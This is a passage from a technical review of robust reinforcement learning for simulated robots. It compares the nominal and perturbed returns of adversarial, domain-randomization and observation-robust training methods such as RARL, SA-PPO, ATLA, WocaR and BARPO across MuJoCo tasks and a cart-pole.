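A smaller RRLS experiment gives an indication of NR-MDP's nominal return. After training, Zouitine and colleagues ran each NR-MDP policy against the adversary it had trained with. This adversary changes actions, not physics, so the robot's masses and friction stayed at their defaults. The table compares these returns with NR-MDP's average on the test grid and with the nominal returns that Tanabe and colleagues reported for standard TD3 (two for Hopper, from separate experiments).

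| Task | NR-MDP against its own adversary | NR-MDP, average on the grid | Standard TD3, nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,580 | 4,198 | 3,020 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 | 11,300 |
| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 | 3,010 and 3,480 |
| HumanoidStandup | 93,700 | 92,972 | 108,000 |
| Walker2d | 5,170 | 1,501 | 4,180 |

Even with an adversary interfering, NR-MDP's return was 3% below standard TD3's on HalfCheetah and 13% below on HumanoidStandup, and it was well above TD3's on Ant and Walker2d. NR-MDP's nominal return is probably higher, because without the adversary the policy would have full control of the motors. But a policy can also come to rely on its adversary and do worse without it. The comparison favors NR-MDP, which trained for 5 million steps, while most of the TD3 policies trained for 2 million.

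If these estimates are roughly right, NR-MDP, the method with the lowest RRLS scores, loses little nominal return overall and gains on some robots. Its low scores then come from the altered robots, which it was not trained on. On HalfCheetah, its nominal return could even be much higher than that of domain randomization or M2TD3, which averaged 6,170 and 4,001 over the grid, so a table of nominal returns might reverse the RRLS ranking for that robot.

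The same experiment suggests that RARL's adversary, which was trained to reduce the policy's return, wasn't very effective. On Hopper, RARL's policies earned 1,040 against their own adversary but only 276 on average over an evenly spaced grid of test-robot parameters. On Walker2d, they earned 3,450 against the adversary and 2,493 on the grid. Either the adversary never found the difficult settings, or the policy learned to handle only the disturbances that adversary tended to produce. In both cases, the policy would have spent much of its training on disturbances that taught it little about the test robots.

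### Undisturbed error on a cart-pole

An earlier study of a much simpler robot, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022), reports what RRLS leaves out. It trains policies to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart at the centre of its track, using safe-control-gym, an open-source suite for testing safe and robust controllers. The main experiments compare two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, with RARL and with RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries.

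After training, Glossop and colleagues disturbed the sensor readings, the motor commands or the pole. They used random noise, a sudden lasting change, a brief impulse and two kinds of repeating wave. No algorithm did best under every disturbance. RAP did best when random noise affected the commands. PPO did best against lasting changes to the commands or the sensor readings, and it kept almost its full return when such changes to the command were no larger than 5 newtons. RARL was slightly ahead when a steady force pushed on the pole. Glossop and colleagues conclude that the robust algorithms "did not consistently provide substantially better performance" than standard ones.

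Their scoring may hide some of the differences because it divides each episode's return by the number of steps the episode lasted, up to 250. If an episode ends when the pole falls, a policy that balances well for 100 steps and then drops the pole could score nearly as well as one that balances for all 250.

The supplementary experiments use a different measure, the root-mean-square error between the robot's state and its target, so lower is better. They also include PPO with domain randomization. The table lists errors with no disturbance, with the robot's physical parameters at 1.5 times their default values, and with random taps on the pole. PPO appears twice because Glossop and colleagues ran it separately for the two groups of tests.

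| Training | Undisturbed | Parameters × 1.5 | Random taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.18 | 17.3 | 20.6 |
| Domain randomization, narrow range | 0.15 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| Domain randomization, medium range | 0.16 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| Domain randomization, wide range | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| PPO (second group) | 0.22 | 17.6 | 20.1 |
| RARL, adversary strength 0.01 | 0.53 | 17.9 | 16.5 |
| RARL, strength 0.1 | 4.74 | 18.0 | 21.7 |
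| RARL, strength 0.5 | 2.98 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| RARL, strength 1.0 | 6.85 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| RAP, four strengths | 0.21–0.24 | 16.9–17.6 | 16.4–19.8 |

Domain randomization over the medium range cut the error on the altered robot from 17.3 to 0.33 without raising the error on the undisturbed one. The wide range raised the undisturbed error by about half, or 0.1, which is tiny compared with the errors of 17 or more that PPO made on the altered robot. The narrow range helped much less on the altered robot, probably because that robot falls just outside it. For example, the altered robot's pole is 0.75 long, while the narrow range only goes up to 0.7. The medium and wide ranges both include the altered robot.

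On this task, RARL at strength 0.5 had a third of PPO's error on the altered robot but 14 times PPO's undisturbed error. The weakest adversary more than doubled the undisturbed error and gave almost no protection. Undisturbed error was higher at strength 0.1 than at 0.5, so it didn't rise steadily with strength, and unlucky or unstable training probably contributed as well as caution. RAP's errors were close to PPO's in all three columns, so it barely affected undisturbed performance and gave very little protection against these disturbances. It did no better than PPO even against mild noise in the commands, although it was trained against adversaries that altered its actions.

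Another of the added methods, WCPG (worst cases policy gradients), trains on the average of the worst episodes rather than of all episodes. At one setting, its error was 8% higher than PPO's without disturbances, but 62% lower with changed parameters and 85% lower with noise in sensors and commands. Glossop and colleagues built WCPG on SAC, so the base algorithm may explain part of the difference.

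Whether standard algorithms are about as robust as those designed for robustness therefore depends on which methods and disturbances are compared. The claim holds reasonably well for RARL and RAP, but domain randomization did far better than PPO when the cart-pole's physics changed.

Domain randomization lost its advantage on a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor had to fly in a circle. Its error stopped falling during training and stayed above PPO's, even without disturbances. Glossop and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in a poor solution and that the randomization ranges are harder to tune on complex tasks. RARL and RAP learned to fly the circle about as well as PPO and were more robust than it to the kind of disturbance each had trained on.

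Adding ordinary random noise during training lowered return more clearly. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP on the cart-pole with and without noise, and the policies trained without it almost always did best, even in tests with noise. Training with noisy sensor readings reduced the return to nearly zero. Training PPO for twice as long with noisy forces did not recover the lost return.

### Robust-Gymnasium has curves but no shared test

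Robust-Gymnasium (2025) covers many more situations than RRLS. Its 60-odd tasks include the usual MuJoCo robots, mazes, robot arms, dexterous hands, a humanoid, and tasks with safety limits or several cooperating agents. The disturbances can be random noise, an adversary, a change in the robot's body or an outside event. One adversary is a large language model that receives the robot's state and reward and returns a falsified state. When Gu and colleagues used this adversary against PPO on Ant, return fell further than with random noise from the same range.

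Their experiments cover ten algorithms, but on different tasks and with different disruptions:

| Algorithms | Task | Disruption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, SAC (standard) | HalfCheetah | noise | return fell as noise grew |
| OMPO (robust) | Ant, Hopper | gravity and wind; torso and foot length | return fell well below the undisturbed level |
| RSC, ATLA, DBC (robust) | robot arm opening a door or lifting an object | linked changes, such as an object's position and color | RSC was the most stable |
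| PCRPO, CRPO (with safety limits) | Walker2d | noise in actions or in the safety signal | PCRPO held up better |
| MAPPO, IPPO (several agents) | HalfCheetah with two agents | noise in observations, actions or rewards | return fell for both |

Of the four robust algorithms, only OMPO (occupancy-matching policy optimization, designed for changing dynamics) ran on the standard MuJoCo robots. Of the other three, RSC rewrites past experience so that the policy relies less on accidental correlations, such as a link between an object's color and its position. ATLA trains against an adversary that falsifies observations, and DBC learns a compact description of the state.

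These experiments can't show whether robust algorithms do better or worse than standard ones, because no robust algorithm was tested on the same task and disruption as a standard one. Gu and colleagues also plot the returns as learning curves without a table of values, so exact returns with and without disruption can't be compared. OMPO's drop in return on Ant is particularly hard to interpret because gravity varied between its normal value and twice that during training, so even the best possible policy would probably have had a lower return than on the nominal robot.

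Two of the results suggest that disturbances can help on an undisturbed task. When Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah with noisy rewards and then tested it without noise, its return seemed higher than with ordinary training. PCRPO's performance on Walker2d was also higher with noise than without. Gu and colleagues used only three random seeds for single-agent tasks, so either gain could be luck. The standard baselines may also have been weak. For example, SAC learns from stored experience, but it kept only 4,096 time steps in these experiments, compared with a million for TD3 in RRLS.

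### Larger comparisons since 2025

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library by an overlapping team, compares 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones on the same tests, which cover 220 perturbations across locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. The team trained each algorithm with five seeds, froze the resulting policies and ran 20 episodes per condition. Some of the algorithms learn by trial and error, like those discussed so far, while others learn offline from a fixed set of recorded data.

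Chen and colleagues normalized each task's returns using two reference returns and grouped the perturbations into four severity levels. Robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Both groups' scores declined between those levels.

The robust algorithms' lead was largest at the mildest level, where conditions were closest to nominal. If these algorithms gave up a lot of nominal return to protect against severe disturbances, their lead should be smallest, or negative, at that level and grow as the disturbances become more severe. This is only indirect evidence against a large loss of nominal return, because even the mildest level includes a perturbation and the lead may not come from robustness. Chen and colleagues note that the gains partly reflect the strength of the algorithm that each robust method builds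 on.

The narrowing lead also doesn't mean that robust algorithms lose a larger share of their return than standard ones. In a hypothetical case where standard algorithms fell from 60 points to 30 and robust ones from 70 to 35, both would lose half their return, but the lead would shrink from 10 points to 5.

Averages over so many algorithms hide large differences. Algorithms that learn by trial and error often gained a lot from robust training, while most offline algorithms, which learn from fixed data, performed about as well as the algorithms they were based on. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fixed data may not cover the test conditions. They also found that a method's intended purpose does not reliably predict where it performs best. Domain randomization with SAC was best against changed physics, as expected, but also against delayed actions. A version of ATLA, which is meant for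 corrupted observations, was best against altered actions too.

Even the strongest robust algorithms did badly when several disturbances occurred together. Chen and colleagues tested RORL, the best of the offline robust algorithms, and that version of ATLA on Hopper and Pusher with combined changes to physics, timing and other conditions. Both algorithms scored less than half of their nominal score.

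A policy can also earn a high return and still fail in other ways. In a test where a robot arm opens a drawer, SPiDR, a robust method with safety constraints, and PPO with domain randomization both achieved 99.6% task performance. SPiDR stayed within the limits on joint movement in 84% of episodes, but PPO with domain randomization exceeded them in every episode.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) compares the nominal returns of standard and robust baselines with those of AD-RRL, a method that uses a diffusion model to help train a robust policy. On five MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, AD-RRL learned at least as quickly as every baseline and matched or exceeded its final nominal return, with the clearest gains on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. When Foffano and colleagues varied the physics of two balancing tasks, AD-RRL generally did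 as well as the baselines or better, except with very heavy carts on InvertedPendulum, where most methods failed. They conclude that AD-RRL gains robustness without sacrificing performance in the training environment. Their curves support this relative to the baselines they ran, but a stronger standard algorithm could still achieve a higher nominal return.

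## How much return is given up to withstand corrupted observations?

In the main comparisons on four MuJoCo robots, the effect of defences against corrupted sensor readings on nominal return ranged from a gain of about a fifth to a loss of about half. Nearly all the defences raised nominal return on Hopper. The large losses occurred on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, but the same defence on the same robot could lose half its nominal return in one experiment and 5% in another. Some of the loss therefore comes from how the policies are trained, and a 2026 method removed most of it.

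### The state-adversarial model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe the problem as a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). When the robot is in state *s*, an adversary ν replaces the reading with ν(*s*), which must belong to a set *B*(*s*) of allowed readings. The policy chooses its action from the false reading, while the physics continue from the true state:

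$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t)$$

In the experiments, the adversary can shift every component of the observation at once, each by at most ε on a normalized scale. On Hopper with ε = 0.075, it can shift each of the 11 components by up to 0.075.

For any fixed policy, finding the most damaging adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. Finding the best policy is harder because it may have to be stochastic, and sometimes no single policy is best in every state.

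A task with three states shows why. The best nominal policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. If the adversary makes state 1 look like state 2, and states 2 and 3 look like state 1, this policy chooses the wrong action in every state and earns nothing. A random policy ignores its observations, so the adversary can't harm it. It earns some reward, though less than the best policy earns without interference. In this task, a robust policy must give up some nominal return because the adversary can make a state look like one that calls for a different action.

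### SA-PPO: a penalty on sensitivity

The first defence makes the policy less sensitive to its readings. Zhang and colleagues prove that the value an adversary can take away is limited by how much a false reading can change the policy's action probabilities:

$$\max_s \big[ V_\pi(s) - V_{\pi \circ \nu^*}(s) \big] \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

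Here *V* is expected discounted return, ν\* is the worst adversary, and *D*<sub>TV</sub> is total variation distance. At γ = 0.99, the constant α is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward. Two discounted returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if a false reading changes the action probabilities by less than about 1%. The bound motivates the method but guarantees little in practice.

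SA-PPO adds a penalty to PPO's training objective. PPO's policy outputs a mean command μ(*s*) for each motor and adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, so the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

with a weight κ. For a single motor with a noise level of 0.5, a false reading that moves the mean command from 0.6 to 0.4 adds ½ × 0.2² / 0.5² = 0.08. Computing the exact maximum over *B*(*s*) is too expensive. SA-PPO either searches for a damaging reading with noisy gradient steps or uses convex relaxation, which calculates an upper limit on how far the network's output can move.

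A penalty weight κ that is too large pushes training toward a policy that sends the same command whatever its sensors register. Such a policy has a penalty of zero, but it can't walk. In a later test on Hopper, the largest weight (κ = 1) produced a nominal return of 1,436, less than half of standard PPO's 3,167.

The 2020 results were favorable with better weights. The convex version had a nominal return of 3,704 on Hopper, compared with 3,168 for PPO, and lost 3% on Walker2d. On Humanoid, a task with 376 readings, its nominal return was 6,401, compared with 5,271 for PPO, and its return under the strongest attack was 4,690, compared with 884 for PPO. The version with noisy gradient steps did even better on Humanoid, with a return of 6,624 nominally and 6,074 under the strongest attack.

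Zhang and colleagues also trained PPO on attacked observations. Even when only half the training steps contained an attack, nominal return fell by about 95% on Hopper and Humanoid, and the walker ended with a negative return. These policies were no more robust than standard ones. They had failed to learn the task at all, so their losses do not measure how much return is given up for robustness.

The same penalty on DDPG raised nominal return from 1,870 to 4,540 on Walker2d and from 1,487 to 2,254 on Ant. However, the baselines were weak. Standard TD3 earned 4,180 on the undisturbed Walker2d in Tanabe and colleagues' experiments. InvertedPendulum gives a clearer comparison because standard DDPG already earned the maximum return of 1,000 without an attack. The policy trained with the convex penalty earned 1,000 with and without an attack, while standard DDPG fell to 92 under attack.

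### ATLA: training against a learned attacker

A policy can be insensitive to changes in its observations and still take risks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, illustrate this with a small grid world containing traps. The agent uses an exact table instead of a neural network, so there is no irregular function approximation to smooth out. Its best route still passes so close to a trap that an adversary can repeatedly drive the agent into it by shifting the agent's observed position by one square.

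ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) alternates updates between the agent and an adversary, as RARL does, but its adversary alters the agent's observations. The adversary receives the true state and outputs a shift for each observed value. Both learn with PPO, and each gets one update per round.

The attacker needs no access to the policy's network, and it was much stronger than earlier attacks. Against a standard PPO policy on HalfCheetah, it made the robot run backwards, which reduced return from 7,117 to −660. The best earlier attack mostly made the robot stop, which reduced return to 489.

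ATLA's other idea is to give the controller memory, because a sequence of readings and actions may narrow down the true state even when a single false reading doesn't reveal it. In the grid world, a controller with eight internal memory states nearly eliminated the adversary's effect. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries information forward from earlier time steps. They also tested a combination of ATLA, memory and SA-PPO's penalty.

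### WocaR: estimating the worst case directly

Training an attacker requires extra simulation. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this with WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust RL), which trains a second critic to predict the policy's return under the worst attack. Its target is

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a')$$

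where *A*<sub>adv</sub>(*s′*) contains every action that a false reading could trick the policy into taking. If small shifts in the readings can move a motor command anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, the critic uses the worst command in that interval. The minimum resembles the one in M3DDPG, which was too cautious for robots whose physics stay fixed. It is a better fit here because the attacks in these tests do change at every step.

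WocaR uses convex relaxation to estimate the range of actions the policy could take under the allowed observations, and this range can be wider than the true one. Even a perfectly trained critic would then give only a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the policy may guard against actions that no allowed observation could produce.

WocaR's training objective combines the ordinary PPO objective, the worst-case critic's prediction and a sensitivity penalty like SA-PPO's. The penalty gets more weight in states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted returns. For example, it might get more weight when a walker is about to land on one foot than when it is standing securely on both feet.

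Liang and colleagues describe WocaR's nominal returns as competitive with those of the other defences. They report that it needed half as many training steps as ATLA on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The walker trained with WocaR learned to lower its body, while one trained with PA-ATLA, a variant of ATLA with a stronger attacker, hopped on one leg.

### Returns on four robots

The table gives nominal return, return under the strongest attack tried and, in brackets, the loss in nominal return relative to standard PPO in the same set of experiments. The 2021 results come from the ATLA paper. The 2026 results come from *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, for which Li, Lv and colleagues retrained the earlier defences. Their comparison includes RADIAL-PPO, which penalizes the policy using calculated bounds on its network's outputs.

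| Experiments | Training | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| 2021 | SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 (−17%) | 4,487 / 2,908 (0%) | 3,632 / 3,028 (+49%) | 4,292 / 2,511 (+25%) |
| 2021 | ATLA | 2,559 / 976 (+19%) | 3,138 / 2,213 (+30%) | 5,417 / 2,170 (+24%) | 4,894 / 33 (+14%) |
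| 2021 | PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 (+3%) | 2,785 / 1,259 (+38%) | 5,609 / −886 (+21%) | 5,696 / −513 (0%) |
| 2021 | ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 (−10%) | 3,920 / 3,219 (+12%) | 5,766 / 2,485 (+19%) | 5,612 / 716 (+1%) |
| 2021 | ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 (−4%) | 3,842 / 3,239 (+14%) | 6,157 / 4,806 (+13%) | 5,359 / 3,765 (+6%) |
| 2026 | PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
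| 2026 | SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 (−14%) | 4,875 / 997 (−5%) | 4,780 / 1,443 (+5%) | 5,367 / 2,355 (0%) |
| 2026 | RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 (−6%) | 2,531 / 426 (+46%) | 4,739 / 1,327 (+6%) | 4,358 / 2,364 (+19%) |
| 2026 | WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 (−18%) | 4,226 / 1,064 (+9%) | 4,723 / 2,270 (+6%) | 4,069 / 1,830 (+24%) |

On Hopper, every defence except plain ATLA had a higher nominal return than PPO. SA-PPO's nominal return also varied less, with a standard deviation of 2 over 50 episodes in the 2021 experiments, compared with 542 for PPO.

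The largest loss of unperturbed return is 49%, for SA-PPO on HalfCheetah in 2021. The policy withstood attacks well, with a return of 3,028, but it was slow even without them. ATLA with memory and the SA penalty did much better, with returns of 6,157 without attacks and 4,806 under attack, so robustness at this attack size doesn't require a 49% loss.

In 2026, SA-PPO's nominal return on HalfCheetah was only 5% below PPO's. SA-PPO's nominal return was higher than in 2021, but its return under attack was less than half as high. A smaller penalty weight would explain both changes, since Li and colleagues tuned the weights themselves. The loss also looked smaller because PPO's nominal return had dropped by 29% since 2021. Measured against the 2021 PPO policy, WocaR's loss on HalfCheetah would be 34% instead of 6%.

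Memory accounts for some of the return that ATLA appears to give up. Adding memory to PPO, without any robust training, lowered nominal return by 38% on Walker2d and 21% on HalfCheetah. The combined method's return was higher than that of PPO with memory by 38% on Walker2d, 10% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, but 6% lower on Ant. Adversarial training was therefore probably not responsible for the combined method's losses on Walker2d and HalfCheetah relative to PPO without memory, though a designer free to choose any network would still compare the method with the best standard policy.

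Small differences in the table mean little. For each method and robot in 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies and reported the one with the median return under attack. That policy's nominal return may not be typical of the other 20. Li and colleagues used the median of 17 runs. Returns under attack aren't comparable between the two years either, because the 2026 tests added PA-AD, a stronger attack that trains an adversary to find the most harmful direction to push the policy's actions. On Walker2d, PA-AD reduced SA-PPO's return to 997, compared with 3,356 under the learned attack from the ATLA work.

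### Getting stuck at robust but slow policies

Li and colleagues argue that most of this loss is avoidable in principle. In their theory, the adversary can only produce readings that don't change which action is best. The best nominal policy is then also the best policy under attack, so the conflict in the three-state task can't arise. This assumption is strong for a robot whose best torque varies continuously with its posture, and the fixed attack sizes in the MuJoCo experiments don't guarantee that it holds.

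Even when a single policy is best on both measures, training may not find it. Policy gradient methods increase return in small steps and stop where no small change helps, at what Li and colleagues call a first-order stationary policy. They claim that standard training tends to stop at fragile policies with high nominal return, because nothing in its objective favors robust ones. Adversarial training tends to stop at robust policies with low nominal return, because the adversary changes the optimization landscape.

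In an invented example, a robot can learn a list of three gaits. Training can move only from one gait to the next in the list, and only if return rises.

| Gait | Return with no attack | With the strongest attack | With a milder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shuffle | 1,000 | 900 | 950 |
| Half-speed walk | 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Fast run | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,700 |

Standard training progresses from a shuffle to a walk to a run. The run is the best gait under every condition, but training against the strongest attack never gets past the shuffle because the intermediate walk is too fragile. Training against the milder attack can still reach the run.

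Li and colleagues found the same kind of trap in a task with two states and two actions, where training from about a third of starting policies ended at a poor solution. They also prove that there are tasks in which adversarial training stops at a policy whose nominal return, measured from the lowest possible return, is less than half that of standard training. Neither result shows how common these traps are on a simulated robot, where nobody can map the whole optimization landscape.

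Their remedy, BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization), changes the attacker's goal. The policy still maximizes its return under attack, but the attacker chooses the reading that changes the policy's actions most, whether or not that change does the most harm:

$$\max_\theta V^{\pi_\theta \circ \nu^\diamond}, \qquad \nu^\diamond(s) = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

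SA-PPO and BARPO both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, which measures how far apart two distributions are. SA-PPO bases its penalty on this measure to discourage any change in the actions, while BARPO uses it to pick the false reading and then trains the policy to earn a high return despite that reading. BARPO therefore allows a policy to respond strongly to false readings if the response does no harm. The full method, BAR-PPO, also includes the ordinary PPO objective, which Li and colleagues call guidance.

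The next table compares BAR-PPO with ARPO, which trains against the strongest adversary. It uses the same format and attack sizes as the main table, with the 2026 PPO policies as the baseline.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 (+32%) | 2,095 / 1,270 (+55%) | 1,412 / 1,079 (+72%) | 1,709 / 1,648 (+68%) |
| ARPO with guidance | 3,699 / 1,130 (−20%) | 4,206 / 2,496 (+10%) | 4,997 / 1,086 (+1%) | 5,390 / 1,185 (0%) |
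| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 (−20%) | 4,732 / 2,699 (−2%) | 4,837 / 3,181 (+4%) | 5,024 / 2,825 (+7%) |

ARPO gave up a great deal of nominal return for little gain in return under attack. With guidance, its nominal return on HalfCheetah rose from 1,412 to 4,997 while its return under attack stayed the same. On Hopper and Walker2d, guidance raised both returns. ARPO's low nominal returns on these three robots were therefore a failure of training, as Li and colleagues claim. On Ant, guidance more than tripled nominal return but lowered return under attack by 28%, so the two may really conflict on that robot.

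BARPO's milder attacker mainly improves robustness. BAR-PPO's return under attack was nearly three times that of guided ARPO on HalfCheetah and more than twice on Ant, while its nominal return was 3% and 7% lower, respectively. On all four robots, its return under attack was also 4% to 154% higher than the best of SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO.

The milder attacker alone did not eliminate the loss of nominal return. Without guidance, BARPO roughly doubled ARPO's nominal return, but the improvements that Li and colleagues report imply that it still fell about 28% short of PPO on HalfCheetah and 32% short on Ant. The same improvements imply that unguided BARPO earned higher returns under attack than BAR-PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so on those two robots guidance made the usual trade of some robustness for higher nominal return.

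ATLA's results also cast doubt on whether the strongest adversary explains all of ARPO's losses. Like ARPO, ATLA is trained to maximize return against the worst attacker, yet plain ATLA lost 24% on HalfCheetah in 2021, compared with 72% for ARPO, and had twice ARPO's return under attack. Longer training or a different way of finding the attacks may have helped ATLA avoid the traps.

Li and colleagues measure robustness by the share of nominal return that an attack removes, which can also be misleading because a policy that barely moves has little return to lose. On Ant, the strongest attack removed only 4% of ARPO's return and 44% of BAR-PPO's, but BAR-PPO still earned 71% more than ARPO under that attack.

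### Attacks on readings and actions together

A real robot can have noisy sensors and unreliable motors at the same time. Erdem and Üre (2025), in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, model this as an action and state-adversarial MDP (ASA-MDP). A single adversary receives the true state, shifts the policy's reading of it within a bound, and disturbs the policy's command. The motors receive *a* + η*ā*, where *a* is the policy's action, *ā* is the adversary's action, and η sets the strength of the disturbance. If the strength of one attack is set to zero, only the other attack remains, and if both are zero, the task is the ordinary one.

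The command disturbance differs slightly from Tessler and colleagues' blend because the policy's own action keeps its full weight. If the policy commands 0.6 and the adversary commands −1 at a strength of 0.1, the motor receives 0.5, whereas the blend would give 0.44.

Erdem and Üre found that policies trained against corrupted observations were not necessarily robust to altered actions, and vice versa. Policies trained against only one kind of attack remained highly vulnerable to both together. ATLA's strong result against altered actions in Chen and colleagues' benchmark suggests that some protection may still carry over.

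Training against both disturbances at once was not enough either, because the adversary often failed to balance them. If disturbing the motors works well early in training, the adversary may do little else, and the policy then gets little practice with false readings. In Erdem and Üre's algorithm, ASA-PPO, the adversary learns how to divide a limited attack budget between readings and actions.

Erdem and Üre tested ASA-PPO in MuJoCo Playground, a newer collection of simulated robot tasks, against standard PPO and training with one type of attack. ASA-PPO was more robust to attacks on observations, on actions and on both. They also report that it outperformed the baselines in the default settings, which would mean a gain in nominal return rather than a loss. The tasks differ from those of the four robots above, so this result doesn't establish that a policy could withstand both kinds of attack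 on HalfCheetah or Ant without losing nominal return.

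## How does the cost depend on the strength of the perturbations used in training?

Stronger perturbations in training can lower nominal return, but the loss doesn't grow steadily with strength. In one comparison, training at a fixed strength cut the return of PPO policies by more than half on two robots when the physics were close to nominal, while the same strength barely affected SAC policies. The PPO policies also did worse when the physics changed a lot, so they had probably failed to learn the task rather than given up speed for safety. Several methods avoid such failures by adjusting the strength during training. Some also reduce the loss of nominal return by requiring less robustness from the final policy.

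### What to expect as strength grows

Strength can mean the width of a range of masses, the largest force an adversary may apply or the size of a false sensor reading. In each case, a stronger setting gives a larger uncertainty set. If Ω₁ lies inside Ω₂, then

$$\max_\pi \min_{\omega \in \Omega_2} J(\pi, \omega) \;\le\; \max_\pi \min_{\omega \in \Omega_1} J(\pi, \omega)$$

A larger set of perturbations can only lower the return a policy can guarantee, but nominal return doesn't have to fall as the set grows. In an invented example, a robot can choose from three gaits.

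| Gait | Nominal friction | Moderate friction | Extreme friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright run | 5,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Crouching run | 4,000 | 3,800 | 1,000 |
| Wide-legged run | 4,500 | 3,500 | 3,000 |

If the uncertainty set contains only nominal friction, the upright run has the highest guaranteed return, 5,000. Adding moderate friction makes the crouching run best, with a guaranteed return of 3,800 and a nominal return 20% below the upright run's. Adding extreme friction makes the wide-legged run best, with a guaranteed return of 3,000 and a nominal return 10% below the upright run's. As stronger perturbations are added, the guaranteed return keeps falling, but the loss in nominal return rises and then falls.

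Training can also break down if the perturbations are so strong that the robot falls over whatever it does, because every policy then earns about the same return. When this happens, nominal return drops suddenly instead of declining gradually as the perturbations get stronger. A policy that never learned the task can have the same low nominal return as one that is merely cautious, but the cautious policy should outperform a conventionally trained one under strong perturbations.

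The cart-pole results of Glossop and colleagues fit both patterns. They show signs of caution under the widest domain randomization and signs of failed training under RARL.

### The worst of several models, or their average

Replacing the minimum over the uncertainty set with a mean makes worst-case training milder. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They used MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimization), which shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted return while limiting the size of each shift.

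The robot always acts in the nominal simulator. For each state and action, three simulators with altered physics also calculate what would have happened next. On a cart-pole, for example, they have poles of three different lengths. If *s′*<sub>k</sub> is the next state in simulator *k* and *a′*<sub>k</sub> the policy's action there, the robust critic's target is

$$r + \gamma \min_{k} Q(s'_k, a'_k)$$

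and the "soft-robust" critic's target is

$$r + \gamma \, \frac{1}{3} \sum_{k} Q(s'_k, a'_k)$$

If the three next states are worth 100, 90 and 50, the robust version uses the minimum, 50, and the soft-robust version uses the average, 80. The minimum can come from a different simulator at every step, as in M3DDPG, so the robust version guards against physics that keep changing.

Mankowitz and colleagues trained each version for 30,000 episodes, with five runs per task, and tested it on three settings not used in training. On nine tasks, both robust versions outperformed standard MPO in these settings. Extra data doesn't explain the gain, because standard MPO still did poorly with many more samples and more varied ones. Using more than three simulators gave similar results.

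The main tests leave out the nominal setting, so this result concerns perturbed return. Acting only in the nominal simulator should help nominal return, because all of the policy's experience comes from there. But the robust critic can underestimate how well a fast gait works under nominal physics, so the policy may avoid that gait. The soft-robust critic should underestimate such gaits less often.

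### A budget for departures from the nominal physics

Strength can also be a single number, which makes it easy to adjust. In distributionally robust reinforcement learning, the adversary may replace the nominal distribution of next states, *p*₀, with any distribution *p* whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p*₀ is at most ε. This limit is the robustness budget. The worst expected value within the budget has a convenient form:

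$$\min_{p:\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \| p_0) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_p[V] \;=\; \sup_{\beta > 0} \left\{ -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[e^{-V/\beta}\right] - \beta\varepsilon \right\}$$

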